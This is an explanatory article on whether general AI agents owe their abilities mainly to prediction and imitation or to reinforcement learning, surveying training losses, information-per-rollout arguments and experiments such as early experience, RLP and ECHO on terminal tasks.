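# Imitation and Prediction versus Reinforcement Learning as the Main Route to General Agents

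## What are the rival training methods, and what exactly is claimed?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking a series of actions and observing the result of each. A coding agent types commands into a terminal, a game agent presses controller buttons, and a robot moves its joints. Many agents today run on a language model, a large neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Researchers call an agent general when a single network handles many different tasks, including some it wasn't trained on.

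Developers train these networks in two main ways. One is to have the network predict recorded data, such as a human player's next action or the message a computer returned after a command. The other is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the agent attempts a task and developers score the attempt and adjust the network to make well-scored behaviour more frequent. Many agents are trained both ways, usually with prediction first, and people disagree about how much each method contributes to the agents' ability. Some think prediction supplies nearly all of it, because every recorded step gives feedback while a reward may arrive only once in a long task, and that RL only refines the result. Others think prediction from human records can improve agents only up to a limit, which they can pass only by learning from reward.

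### Policies, rollouts and losses

An agent chooses its actions using a *policy*, a model that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything the agent has observed so far. A *rollout* is one complete run of the policy in an environment. A *reward* is a number that scores what happened. Some games give a reward every few moments, but for an agent working in a computer terminal the reward is usually *sparse*, a single 1 or 0 after a test at the end.

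Here $h_t$ is everything that comes before step $t$, $a_t$ is the action at that step, and $o_t$ is what the environment returns. Training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, to reduce a quantity called the loss.

*Behaviour cloning* starts from records of a demonstrator, often a person and sometimes a stronger model, and trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ to predict what the demonstrator did:

$$L_{\text{clone}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

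The loss for a step is small if the policy gave the demonstrator's action a high probability (about 0.1 for a probability of 90%) and large if it gave that action a low one (4.6 for 1%). Developers of language models use the term supervised fine-tuning, which is the same method when the training data are demonstrations (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Agent Learning via Early Experience*).

*Next-outcome prediction* turns the action into an input and makes the environment's response the target:

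$$L_{\text{outcome}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

A network trained this way is a *world model*. It can estimate what a command would do, but its loss doesn't train it to favour one command over another. To turn it into an agent, developers must either add a planner that compares predicted outcomes or also train the network to choose actions.

RL needs no demonstrator. It tries to raise the expected reward $J$ of the policy's own rollouts, and the simplest way to do so, a method called REINFORCE, follows this gradient, where $R$ is the reward of the whole rollout:

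$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

The term inside the sum is the same as in behaviour cloning. If the reward is one for success and zero for failure, REINFORCE amounts to cloning the policy's own successes and discarding its failures. So the two methods share most of their mathematics, but differ in who took the actions and in the weight each action gets.

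For language models a common form is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training". The trainer samples a group of rollouts from the same prompt and scores each one against the others. Rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

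Suppose two rollouts in a group of sixteen pass the final test. Each success then has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If only one passes, its advantage rises to about +3.9, so rarer successes have more influence on training. If all sixteen fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers tend to draw many more samples per prompt than older methods use, because each rollout is scored only against the others in its group.

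The loss applies that one number to every action token in the rollout:

$$L_{\text{GRPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_{t} \min\big(\rho_t A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of action tokens in the group, $t$ runs over only those tokens, and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the trainer sampled the rollout. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. Many versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

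### One terminal session under each method

For example, an agent might be asked to run a script that writes a report. It types a command, gets an error, and corrects the command. A test program then checks the report.

| Part of the session | Behaviour cloning | Next-outcome prediction | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: run the script and produce `report.csv` | context | context | context |
| Command: `python report.py` | **trained** | context | **trained**, weighted by the advantage |
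| Output: `bash: python: command not found` | context | **trained** | context |
| Command: `python3 report.py` | **trained** | context | **trained**, same weight |
| Output: `wrote report.csv` | context | **trained** | context |
| Final test: pass, reward 1 | unused | unused | sets the weight |

The network computes a probability for every token of the session in any case, so the columns differ only in which tokens count towards the loss. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) build on this in *ECHO*. They observe that in standard GRPO the terminal's output passes through the network and affects later commands, but is left out of the loss. They add a loss term for it, so that a single rollout trains the policy both to choose commands that earn reward and to predict the terminal's replies.

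The origin of the session matters as much as the columns. Behaviour cloning requires sessions from a competent demonstrator, while GRPO requires recent sessions from the policy being trained. Outcome prediction can use either kind, whether the session succeeded or failed, because the terminal's response to a bad command records the machine's behaviour as accurately as its response to a good one.

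Neither cloning nor GRPO singles out the mistake. Cloning this session makes the agent more likely to type `python` first and then recover, unless the developer removes that step from the data. GRPO gives the mistaken command the same positive weight as the correction because the rollout passed, and it can separate the two only by comparing many rollouts. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) treats this equal weighting as a weakness of the method. Next-outcome prediction trains the network to expect "command not found" after `python` on this machine. This does not directly make either command more likely, and only an experiment can show whether it changes what the agent types.

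Ordinary language-model pretraining involves both copying people and predicting outcomes. The model is trained to predict every token of a web page, so if the page records a terminal session, it learns to predict both the user's commands and the computer's outputs. Writers often call both kinds of learning "imitation" or "self-supervised learning". Using one name is fine for a history of the field, but evidence that copying people works doesn't show that predicting consequences works, or vice versa.

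### The claim in four parts

The statement that general agents owe their ability mainly to prediction bundles together several assertions, and each needs its own test:

1. Prediction supplies most of the information that a trained agent has absorbed.
2. Agents improve predictably as developers add recorded behaviour.
3. Prediction is sufficient for a capable agent, with no reward at any stage.
4. RL adds little to what prediction has already built.

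One of these claims can be true while another is false. Prediction could supply almost all of the information while RL still determined whether the agent succeeded, just as the last digit of a safe's combination is a small part of the number but is still needed to open the safe. Steady improvement with more data does not show that prediction is enough, because the success rate can level off before it is high enough to be useful. Even if an agent performs adequately without reward, training with reward might make it much better.

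"Little" is also ambiguous, because a training stage can be large by one measure and small by another. It may refer to compute, the share of processor time spent on RL. By that measure the claim may already be out of date for language models, since Vedder (2026) writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that RL environments now take up most of their training compute. It may refer to ability, meaning whether RL lets an agent solve tasks that it could not have solved before in any reasonable number of attempts. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Or it may refer to conduct, meaning what an agent does by default out of the many things it can do.

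Conduct is the sense that best fits an experiment in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a network to copy 9,875 hours of human play in *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game, then studied a short stretch in which a player crosses an island to one of three launch pads. Random exploration never reached a pad. The cloned policy reached one in 56% of runs, and in 89% after further cloning on 300 selected examples, but it used all three pads, as human players do. The researchers wanted it to use only the left pad, so they ran RL for about a day of game time, with rewards from a model they had trained on rankings of rollouts. The agent then headed for the left pad consistently.

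In this case RL selected among behaviours the policy had already learned by copying. The design favoured that result, because the researchers let RL change only the network's last layer. Still, their test with the right-hand pad also showed the dependence on copying. The fine-tuned policy almost never reached that pad from the right-hand starting points, so there was seldom anything to reward, and the success rate was only about 40% after the same day of training. A round of supervised training on the best-scored fifth of the rollouts fixed this, which is cloning on examples selected using a reward model.

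### Who holds which view

Jelley and colleagues give a practical reason for this order of training. A modern console game has so many possible situations and actions that an agent trained from scratch will usually fail to learn, even with a clear goal. Training it first on recordings of people gives it sensible behaviour from the start.

Three years earlier, the roboticist Eric Jang made a more radical case for prediction. *Just Ask for Generalization* (Jang, 2021) proposed replacing much of RL with supervised learning. His strongest reason is that RL needs more data to get a reliable gradient. A labelled action gives the direction of the update directly. With a reward, the trainer has to estimate how well the policy does across all its starting situations and then which actions were responsible. By Jang's admittedly hand-wavy estimate, a comparable gradient takes roughly $H(s_0) \cdot H(a)$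 times as many rollouts, where the two entropies measure how varied the starting situations and the policy's actions are. He proposed instead to train one model on the behaviour of many policies, good and bad, with each example labelled by its eventual score or a description in words, and then to ask the model for the best kind of behaviour.

Jang's estimate is a stronger argument for putting prediction first than for leaving RL out, because pretraining concentrates a policy on a few plausible actions in each situation, which reduces $H(a)$ and makes RL less demanding.

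In *The Paradigm*, Betker (2025) sees prediction followed by RL as the recipe behind AlphaGo, AlphaStar and ChatGPT, and he regards the RL as more than a finishing touch. His main reason is that RL teaches a model to correct its errors. A model trained to imitate competent people has few examples of how to recover from mistakes those people would never make, so it will fail in ways its data do not cover. RL puts the model in those situations and rewards it for recovering. He adds that by March 2025, reasoning models with broad RL training were overtaking purely predictive ones on every performance benchmark he knew of.

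Vedder expects robots to follow the same path, with large-scale imitation first and then RL in simulators. He argues that imitation alone leaves robots unreliable, and that people cannot keep supplying corrections by hand for each new task. More broadly, he argues that nothing forces a model that only watches to separate causes from coincidences. He cites, among other examples, chat models that treated their own earlier wrong answers as evidence. He reports that long RL training has mostly removed such faults from language models, but his proposal for robots is a research programme that has yet to succeed.

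David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on RL, take the other side in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but they deny that imitation can go much further. New theorems and technologies are by definition missing from the human record, they argue, and a human judge who scores an action before seeing its results cannot reward a strategy they don't appreciate. They therefore want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as an exam result or the strength of a material. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics that started with around a hundred thousand human-made proofs and generated a hundred million more through RL.

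AlphaProof did begin with human proofs, though. The essay also concedes that earlier game-playing systems never got from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones, and that human data gave agents the breadth those systems lacked. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to do without that data, and trains by RL with no pretraining, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company.

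Part of this disagreement is about where the data comes from more than which loss to use. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from their own interactions, partly by using a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, including reward. Zhang and colleagues have language agents try alternative actions at points along an expert's path, then train them to predict what follows, without using reward. This method counts as learning from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense and also as prediction in Jang's sense. Comparing RL with cloning human actions therefore changes both where the actions come from and what kind of feedback the agent gets. Shrivastava and colleagues avoid this problem by running GRPO with and without the extra prediction loss, using the same starting models and tasks.

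## How much more feedback does prediction give than reward?

The case for prediction starts with how much feedback each method gives. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, made this argument famous by comparing intelligence to a cake. At the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2016, he called unsupervised learning the bulk of the cake, supervised learning the icing and RL the cherry, as Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) recounts. He used "unsupervised learning" to mean predicting one part of the data from another, such as the next frames of a video, without labels from people. In a 2019 talk, he called it self-supervised learning instead (LeCun, 2019).

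Soon after the first talk, LeCun (2017) estimated in *A Path to AI* how much feedback each layer gets. A machine that learns purely from reward gets "a few bits for some samples". One that predicts labels supplied by people gets 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and one that predicts video gets millions. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, observing an outcome to which the model gave probability $q$ conveys $-\log_2 q$ bits, which is the prediction loss in different units.

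LeCun cared about the count because a large network needs a lot of information to determine its weights. He borrowed an estimate from Geoffrey Hinton. A brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses and lives for about $10^9$ seconds, so it needs about $10^5$ constraints per second, and Hinton argued that only perception can provide that many.

In LeCun's cake analogy, copying people's actions is part of the icing, and predicting what the world does, including its response to an action, is the bulk of the cake. The difference in feedback is large for a game agent, since a choice among sixteen buttons carries at most 4 bits while the next screen can carry far more. It is smaller for an agent in a terminal, where commands and replies are both text, though a short command can return pages of output. The bit count therefore supports next-outcome prediction more strongly than it supports behaviour cloning.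 LeCun also warned on one slide that the millions of bits in video are unreliable.

### Counting bits per token

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes the same comparison for language models. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from a single prediction. Once the model knows how common each token is, the figure drops to about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, when the model can predict the next token fairly well from the preceding text, Ord puts it at about 3 bits.

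A pass-or-fail mark provides at most 1 bit for an entire rollout. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable rollout length for the reasoning models of the time, and guessed a million for agents working on tasks that take a person an hour or more. Prediction offers about 30,000 bits over 10,000 tokens and about 3 million over a million tokens, compared with at most 1 bit from reward in each case.

Reward's disadvantage grows as tasks get longer, because prediction gives the same few bits per token however long the document is, while RL gives a single reward for the whole rollout. This could affect how RL scales as well as how much compute it needs. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of training rollouts already completed, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times as much compute allows only ten times as many rollouts. Developers could avoid this by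 keeping rollout length fixed, but then they couldn't train on longer tasks.

Ord checks his figure of 3 bits per token against the estimated size of GPT-4. He assumes about $10^{12}$ parameters, which could hold about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and about $10^{13}$ training tokens. That leaves room for 3 bits per token. The close match surprised him, but it depends on counting about 30 bits per parameter, and networks seem to store much less. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which they could only memorise, and found that memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this with an earlier estimate of 2 bits to give a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

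At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model of that size could store only 0.36 bits per token, about an eighth of Ord's figure. If that is how much pretraining stores in the weights, the two ratios fall to about 3,600 and 360,000, even assuming that reward provides its full bit. Prediction still gives far more feedback than reward, so the mistake in the check has little effect on the argument.

### Why reward needs a model that sometimes succeeds

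Reward reaches one bit per rollout only when the policy passes half the time. A mark that the trainer could have guessed in advance carries less information. To see how much less, suppose a task has one correct answer, to which the model gives probability $p$. If the trainer supplies the answer, the model receives

$$I_{\text{answer}} = -\log_2 p$$

If the model has to guess and the trainer marks the guess right or wrong, the average information in the mark is the binary entropy of $p$:

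$$I_{\text{mark}} = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Chance of the right answer | Information when told the answer | Average information in a pass-or-fail mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

At the lowest pass rate, being told the answer gives the model about 92,000 times as much information as a mark on its guess. On average, the answer never carries less information than the mark, although the figures for a pass rate of 0.9 seem to show the mark carrying three times as much. The 0.15 bits given there for the answer applies only when the model's favoured answer is right. If the model's 90% confidence is justified, the answer is something else one time in ten, and learning it then conveys at least 3.3 bits. With only two possible answers, the average over both cases is 0.47 bits, the same as for the mark.

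How bad this looks for RL depends on the scale of the graph. With pass rates on an ordinary scale from 0 to 1, the curves cross in the middle and reward seems competitive. On a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 1, where every factor of ten has equal width, the range from 0.1 to 1 takes up only a fifth of the graph, and reward carries little information across most of the rest. People usually choose the logarithmic scale because each tenfold improvement in the pass rate is supposed to need about the same compute, so width on the graph represents training effort.

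That assumption is open to doubt, because researchers usually find that prediction loss falls as a power of compute. If $-\log p$ follows such a curve, each tenfold improvement takes more compute than the last, so a larger share of the compute is spent at high pass rates, where reward is informative. The logarithmic graph therefore probably exaggerates the share of training in which RL is hopeless.

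But RL does poorly on any scale when the success rate is near zero. If each rollout is 10,000 tokens long, a policy that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts must generate about a billion tokens per success. Under GRPO with groups of sixteen, only about one group in 6,250 would contain a success and so provide any signal, which makes training erratic as well as slow.

Prediction can bring a policy out of this region quickly, because the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose a task takes twenty commands, all of which must be right. A policy that gets each command right half the time completes about one rollout in a million. If training on demonstrations raises that to 90%, it completes about one in eight, and the average information in the final mark rises from 0.00002 bits to about 0.5. This is one reason developers use *mid-training*, a late stage of prediction on data resembling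 the tasks that RL will use. Self-play solves the same problem in games, because an opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near one half.

A pass/fail mark also gives little information when the policy almost always passes. At a 99% pass rate, each rollout gives only 0.08 bits, so Ord suspects that it may be slow to train policies to the very high reliability that many practical uses require.

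### What the weights need to learn

These numbers are upper limits on how much a model could learn from training, and Ord is clear that a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. For prediction, some of the remaining 3 bits per token can't be learned. For example, no amount of training lets a model predict a stranger's telephone number from the sentence before it. Training still changes the weights in response to every digit, and late in pretraining this noise can make it harder to detect what remains to be learned.

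Some bits are also more useful than others. Ord points out that knowing whether an attempt at a task succeeded is nearly always useful for that task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is rarely useful for anything. The main reply to his estimate is therefore that although reward gives few bits, nearly all of them concern the task, while most of what prediction teaches is irrelevant to it.

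*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains how that could work. RL samples several solutions to each problem. Across those samples, the features that affect success correlate with the reward, while the rest vary independently of it and tend to cancel out. A demonstration doesn't indicate which of its details matter. If an expert's terminal session includes an unusual file name, a harmless extra command and the one correction that mattered, cloning trains the policy to reproduce all three, so the network has to store the irrelevant details along with the useful one.

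They offer this as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured directly which bits matter in a large training run. But researchers can test whether RL still works when the trainer lets very little of the network change, as it should if RL needs to store only a little.

John Schulman and Thinking Machines, in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), ran a test of this kind. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way of training a network without changing its original weights. For each weight matrix $W$ it learns two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to the original:

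$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ sets how thin the matrices are, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. Llama-3.1-8B has eight billion parameters, and an adapter for it at rank 1, the lowest possible, has about three million. Schulman and Thinking Machines trained that model by RL on two sets of mathematics problems. They avoided Qwen models because their developers had pretrained them on data that improve their mathematics. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training the whole network. In supervised training on larger sets of examples, low-rank adapters fell behind full training once they ran out of capacity.

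They had expected this result from counting bits. On the harder problem set, they used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run could supply at most 320,000 bits, far fewer than the adapter's three million parameters could hold. They make the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model trained to reason by RL. Its 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most about 5.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte.

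They also prove where the limit comes from. A REINFORCE update is the product of two things, the gradient $S$ of the rollout's log-probability and the advantage. Given the current policy and the training history, $S$ does not depend on the reward function. Only the advantage does, so the update $G$ can reveal no more about the reward function $R$ than the advantage contains:

$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{advantage})$$

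If the advantage can take $B$ distinct values, the right-hand side is at most $\log_2 B$ bits, however large the network is. If the policy never earns any reward, the right-hand side is zero. The proof covers only information about the reward function. The update also depends on observations from the environment during the rollout, and the limit does not cover what a policy might learn about the environment from them.

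Morris and colleagues took the test much further, with an adapter that can have as few as one trainable number. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. With 13 trainable numbers (26 bytes), RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training reached 83%. With 120, RL reached 95% and supervised training 84%.

The run covered 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, so even reinforcement learning, which is said to provide too little feedback, offered up to 90,000 bits of reward. This maximum is over 400 times the 208 bits that the 26-byte adapter could store, yet the model kept most of the improvement. The amount of feedback that a method provides is a poor guide to how much a particular skill requires.

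There are several reasons for caution about this result. The paper's broader table of maths tests lists the model at 88.2% on the same problems before this training, and from that starting point, training 13 numbers adds fewer than four points. The gain is clearer across all six tests in the table, where the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training the whole network raised it to 55.2%. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable numbers to do equally well. The supervised runs used written solutions from outside the model, while RL used the model's own attempts. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that some of RL's advantage may therefore come from the source of the solutions rather than from the reward.

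They suggest that so little could be enough because the model may already have learned what it needed through prediction, so RL only had to change its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. A count of bits can't settle whether RL can also add abilities that the model lacked.

The count does show that RL is a very poor way to teach a model everything from scratch. A model that knows nothing has to learn grammar, facts, programming languages and how computers respond to commands before it can complete almost any task. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network of GPT-4's estimated size can hold about 3.6 trillion bits. Filling it with pass-or-fail marks would take at least 3.6 trillion rollouts, nearly 700,000 times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero used. A useful agent may not need a full network, but the gap is so wide that even a large error in the estimate would hardly affect the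 conclusion.

Both sides of this dispute can be largely right, because the small share of information that RL provides may still be essential. Ord guesses that learning from so little information makes an agent's abilities narrower. He notes that DeepMind's early game agents became superhuman at single games, but that training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. He expects RL to deepen the skills that developers choose and to produce fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining did. If he is right, the shortage of information matters most for generality, though he presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment that tests it.

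### Can rewards be less sparse?

The large ratios are all calculated by assuming one pass-or-fail mark per rollout, but RL doesn't require that. A coding task with ten tests can give eleven different scores, which raises the maximum information per rollout to about 3.5 bits. Ord doubts, however, that a model could extract more than a few useful bits even from a very finely graded score. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model assesses every token the policy produces.

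Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, went further and took the reward from ordinary text, with no tests or human judges. At a chosen point in a document the model writes out a line of reasoning, called a thought, before predicting the next token. The reward is the amount by which the thought improved the prediction:

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

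Here $x_t$ is the token that actually comes next, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $c$ is the thought. The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. If the copy gives the token a 25% chance, a thought that raises this to 50% earns a reward of about +0.69, and one that lowers it to 12.5% earns about −0.69. The trainer compares a group of thoughts about the same token, much as GRPO compares rollouts, and adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens in the thoughts. The method is therefore RL with a reward that measures success at prediction, and it uses no ordinary prediction loss.

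Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried RLP on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model. After RLP training on a billion tokens of text, the model averaged 36.0% on a set of maths and science tests, up from 30.3%. After ordinary prediction on the same text, it averaged 30.9%. RLP uses far more compute per token of text, because the model has to write the thoughts, so the researchers also compared the two methods with equal compute. In that comparison, RLP averaged 43.4% on a similar set of tests using 170 million tokens, while ordinary prediction averaged 38.0% using 6 billion.

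RLP's lead shrank after later training. When both versions of the small model went through the same supervised training and RL, the RLP version finished at 42.5% and the other at 39.9%. On a model with 12 billion parameters, RLP's lead over ordinary pretraining fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. The later stages evidently gave the ordinary versions much of what the RLP versions had gained earlier.

They also compared RLP with an earlier method that rewards a thought only if the model then predicts the token correctly. With equal compute, RLP's graded reward averaged 42.9% and the binary reward averaged 35.7%. This is some evidence that models learn more from richer rewards, but the methods differed in more than the kind of reward, because the earlier one also used a second model to choose which tokens to train on.

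RLP shows that reward need not be scarce in the data, since any document can provide it. It is a weaker answer to the objection that reward gives few bits per token. In these experiments the model received rewards at only one randomly chosen token per document, and in the chosen settings it wrote sixteen thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens about that token. The model can therefore write about 33,000 tokens to get sixteen scores. Each score is a graded number and may carry more than one bit, but most of the computation still goes into text that gets no separate feedback.

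An agent can get dense feedback more easily from the rollout itself, because the environment returns an observation after every action. Thinking Machines note that their limit of about one bit per rollout may apply only to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and GRPO. An RL method that also trains a world model on the observations could learn much more from the same rollout, and ECHO's extra loss term is a simple way to try this with a language model.

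## Does learning to predict the results of actions make a better agent?

A terminal's output gives an agent far more feedback than a final pass-or-fail mark. But learning to predict that output is useful only if it also improves the agent's choice of commands, which the prediction loss does not guarantee.

Some agents, mainly in games and robotics, plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions before taking one. Researchers working on language agents have recently tried a simpler method, in which they train one network both to choose actions and to predict results, but the agent only chooses actions when it runs. Any benefit therefore has to come through the shared weights, since learning what a command does may change which command the network picks. Different groups have added the prediction loss before cloning, during cloning, or during RL.

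### Trying the actions the expert didn't take

A demonstration records what happened after the expert's choice, but not what would have happened after other choices. Zhang and colleagues collected this information by returning to each step of a demonstration, having the model propose other actions, and running them. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, they tried eight alternatives at each of 21,031 steps. With the expert's actions, this gave 189,279 examples of an action and its result. They call such data "early experience" and use it in two ways.

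*Implicit world modelling* trains the network on these examples to predict the result of an action from the situation and the action, all written as text. After one pass over the examples, the network is trained on the demonstrations by ordinary cloning. For web pages and search results, the network learns to predict a summary written by a language model instead of the raw result. Predicting retrieved documents word for word had worked less well, since much of their text had little to do with the query.

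In *self-reflection*, the model sees the expert's action, the alternatives and what each led to, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then trains on the explanation followed by the expert's action. For example, if a shopper has $20 to spend and the expert clicks on a blue shirt for $15, the explanation might be that the red shirt costs $30. This is still behaviour cloning with reasons added, so only implicit world modelling is a direct test of next-outcome prediction.

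Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with plain cloning in eight environments, using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the total number of updates for implicit world modelling the same as for cloning, so its gains don't come from longer training. Both methods beat cloning in all 24 combinations of model and environment. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, as success rates in percent, except for SearchQA, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer:

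| Environment | Cloning | Outcome prediction, then cloning | Cloning with self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (calling software functions) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions needing several searches) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
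| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (working on websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Outcome prediction helped most on WebShop, where pages change in regular ways. Its largest gain there was 18.4 points, with the 3-billion-parameter model. Self-reflection did better on TravelPlanner, where it added 12.8 to 15 points. An itinerary has to satisfy a budget and several other constraints at once, so predicting exactly how much money a flight would leave isn't enough to decide whether to book it. The explanations used in self-reflection address that decision directly.

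Two further comparisons suggest that the observed results matter. In the first, the model wrote explanations for the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to. Training on these explanations made the agent worse than plain cloning, at 25.0% on WebShop and 74.2% on ALFWorld. The second used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response over another, to favour the expert's action over the alternatives, again without showing any results. Training soon collapsed, but the best score before then was 53.1% on WebShop, an improvement over plain cloning about half as large as that from outcome prediction.

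The advantage mostly remained after later training with reward. After the same GRPO training on WebShop, the cloned 8B model scored 80.5% and the one that had first learned to predict outcomes scored 91.4%. On ALFWorld the scores were 93.8% and 97.7%. In the search tasks, the early-experience models stayed ahead on the average of four question sets. But on MuSiQue, the source of the RL training questions, the cloned version of Qwen-2.5-7B scored highest, at 47.7, compared with 46.5 for self-reflection and 45.9 for outcome prediction.

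These results also suggest that RL is more than a minor refinement. On WebShop, RL raised the cloned 8B model's success rate by 33 points, about three times as much as outcome prediction did. Yet GRPO on the same model without demonstrations reached only 0.8%, because the model almost never succeeded and so had almost nothing to learn from. GRPO without demonstrations did raise Qwen-2.5-7B from 0.8% to 64.8%. Outcome prediction and cloning gave RL a much better starting point.

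### Predicting the terminal during RL

The early-experience method needs demonstrations to branch from. ECHO, the method of Shrivastava and colleagues at Microsoft Research, can do without them, because it takes its prediction targets from the rollouts that GRPO already generates. The combined loss is

$$L_{\text{ECHO}} = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\left(-\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{t \in O'} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

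Here $O$ is the set of tokens that came from the environment, and $O'$ is the subset that the terminal itself printed. The researchers excluded warnings about badly formatted commands from $O'$ because the model memorised them within about 60 training steps. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.05. The extra term needs no further rollouts and almost no further computation.

They trained on 8,770 terminal tasks, each of which GPT-5 had solved at least once in sixteen attempts. The agent had up to 16 turns per task, with a pass-or-fail reward at the end. Each run lasted 500 steps. The researchers then tested the agents on 100 held-out tasks of the same kind and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder public set of 89 tasks. The table gives pass@1 in percent:

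| Starting model | Held-out: start | GRPO | ECHO | Terminal-Bench: start | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.2 | 54.9 | 63.7 | 1.57 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.3 | 60.3 | 65.0 | 4.27 | 5.17 | 10.79 |
| Qwen3-8B after cloning | 38.5 | 63.5 | 73.1 | 5.62 | 7.64 | 7.87 |

ECHO roughly doubled GRPO's score on Terminal-Bench for both models that hadn't seen demonstrations, but the number of successes was small. In 445 attempts (five at each of 89 tasks), the 8B model succeeded 12 times with GRPO and 23 times with ECHO, while the 14B model succeeded 23 times with GRPO and 48 times with ECHO. Shrivastava and colleagues put the standard error of each score at about 1.5 points, so chance could explain much of the 8B model's gain but is less likely to explain the 14B model's. The held-out tasks give firmer evidence, since all three models scored between 4.7 and 9.6 points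 higher on them with ECHO than with GRPO.

Some of ECHO's benefit may come from the agent working faster. Terminal-Bench limits the time for each task, and the 8B model ran out of time in 9% of attempts with ECHO, compared with 20% without it. But the 14B model timed out slightly more often with ECHO and still improved more than the 8B model.

To check whether ECHO improves prediction, the researchers measured how well each model predicted terminal output in 2,168 sessions recorded by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. On the held-out tasks, ECHO cut the 8B model's loss from 0.29 to 0.07 per token. GRPO alone barely changed the loss, even though it had raised the model's success rate by more than 20 points. Reward can therefore improve an agent a great deal without making it noticeably better at predicting terminal output.

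### The smaller benefit after demonstrations

The cloned model is the exception to ECHO's headline result. Its developers had trained it on about 15,000 demonstrations from a stronger model, GLM-4.6. On Terminal-Bench, it had 34 successes with GRPO alone and 35 with ECHO added.

Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that part of what demonstrations teach an agent is how terminals behave, which it could also learn by predicting their output. On the held-out tasks, ECHO without demonstrations did as well as demonstrations followed by GRPO (63.7% and 63.5%). On Terminal-Bench, it made up only half the difference. They think the rest is strategy, such as which command to try first and when to stop, which an agent doesn't learn by predicting the terminal's output.

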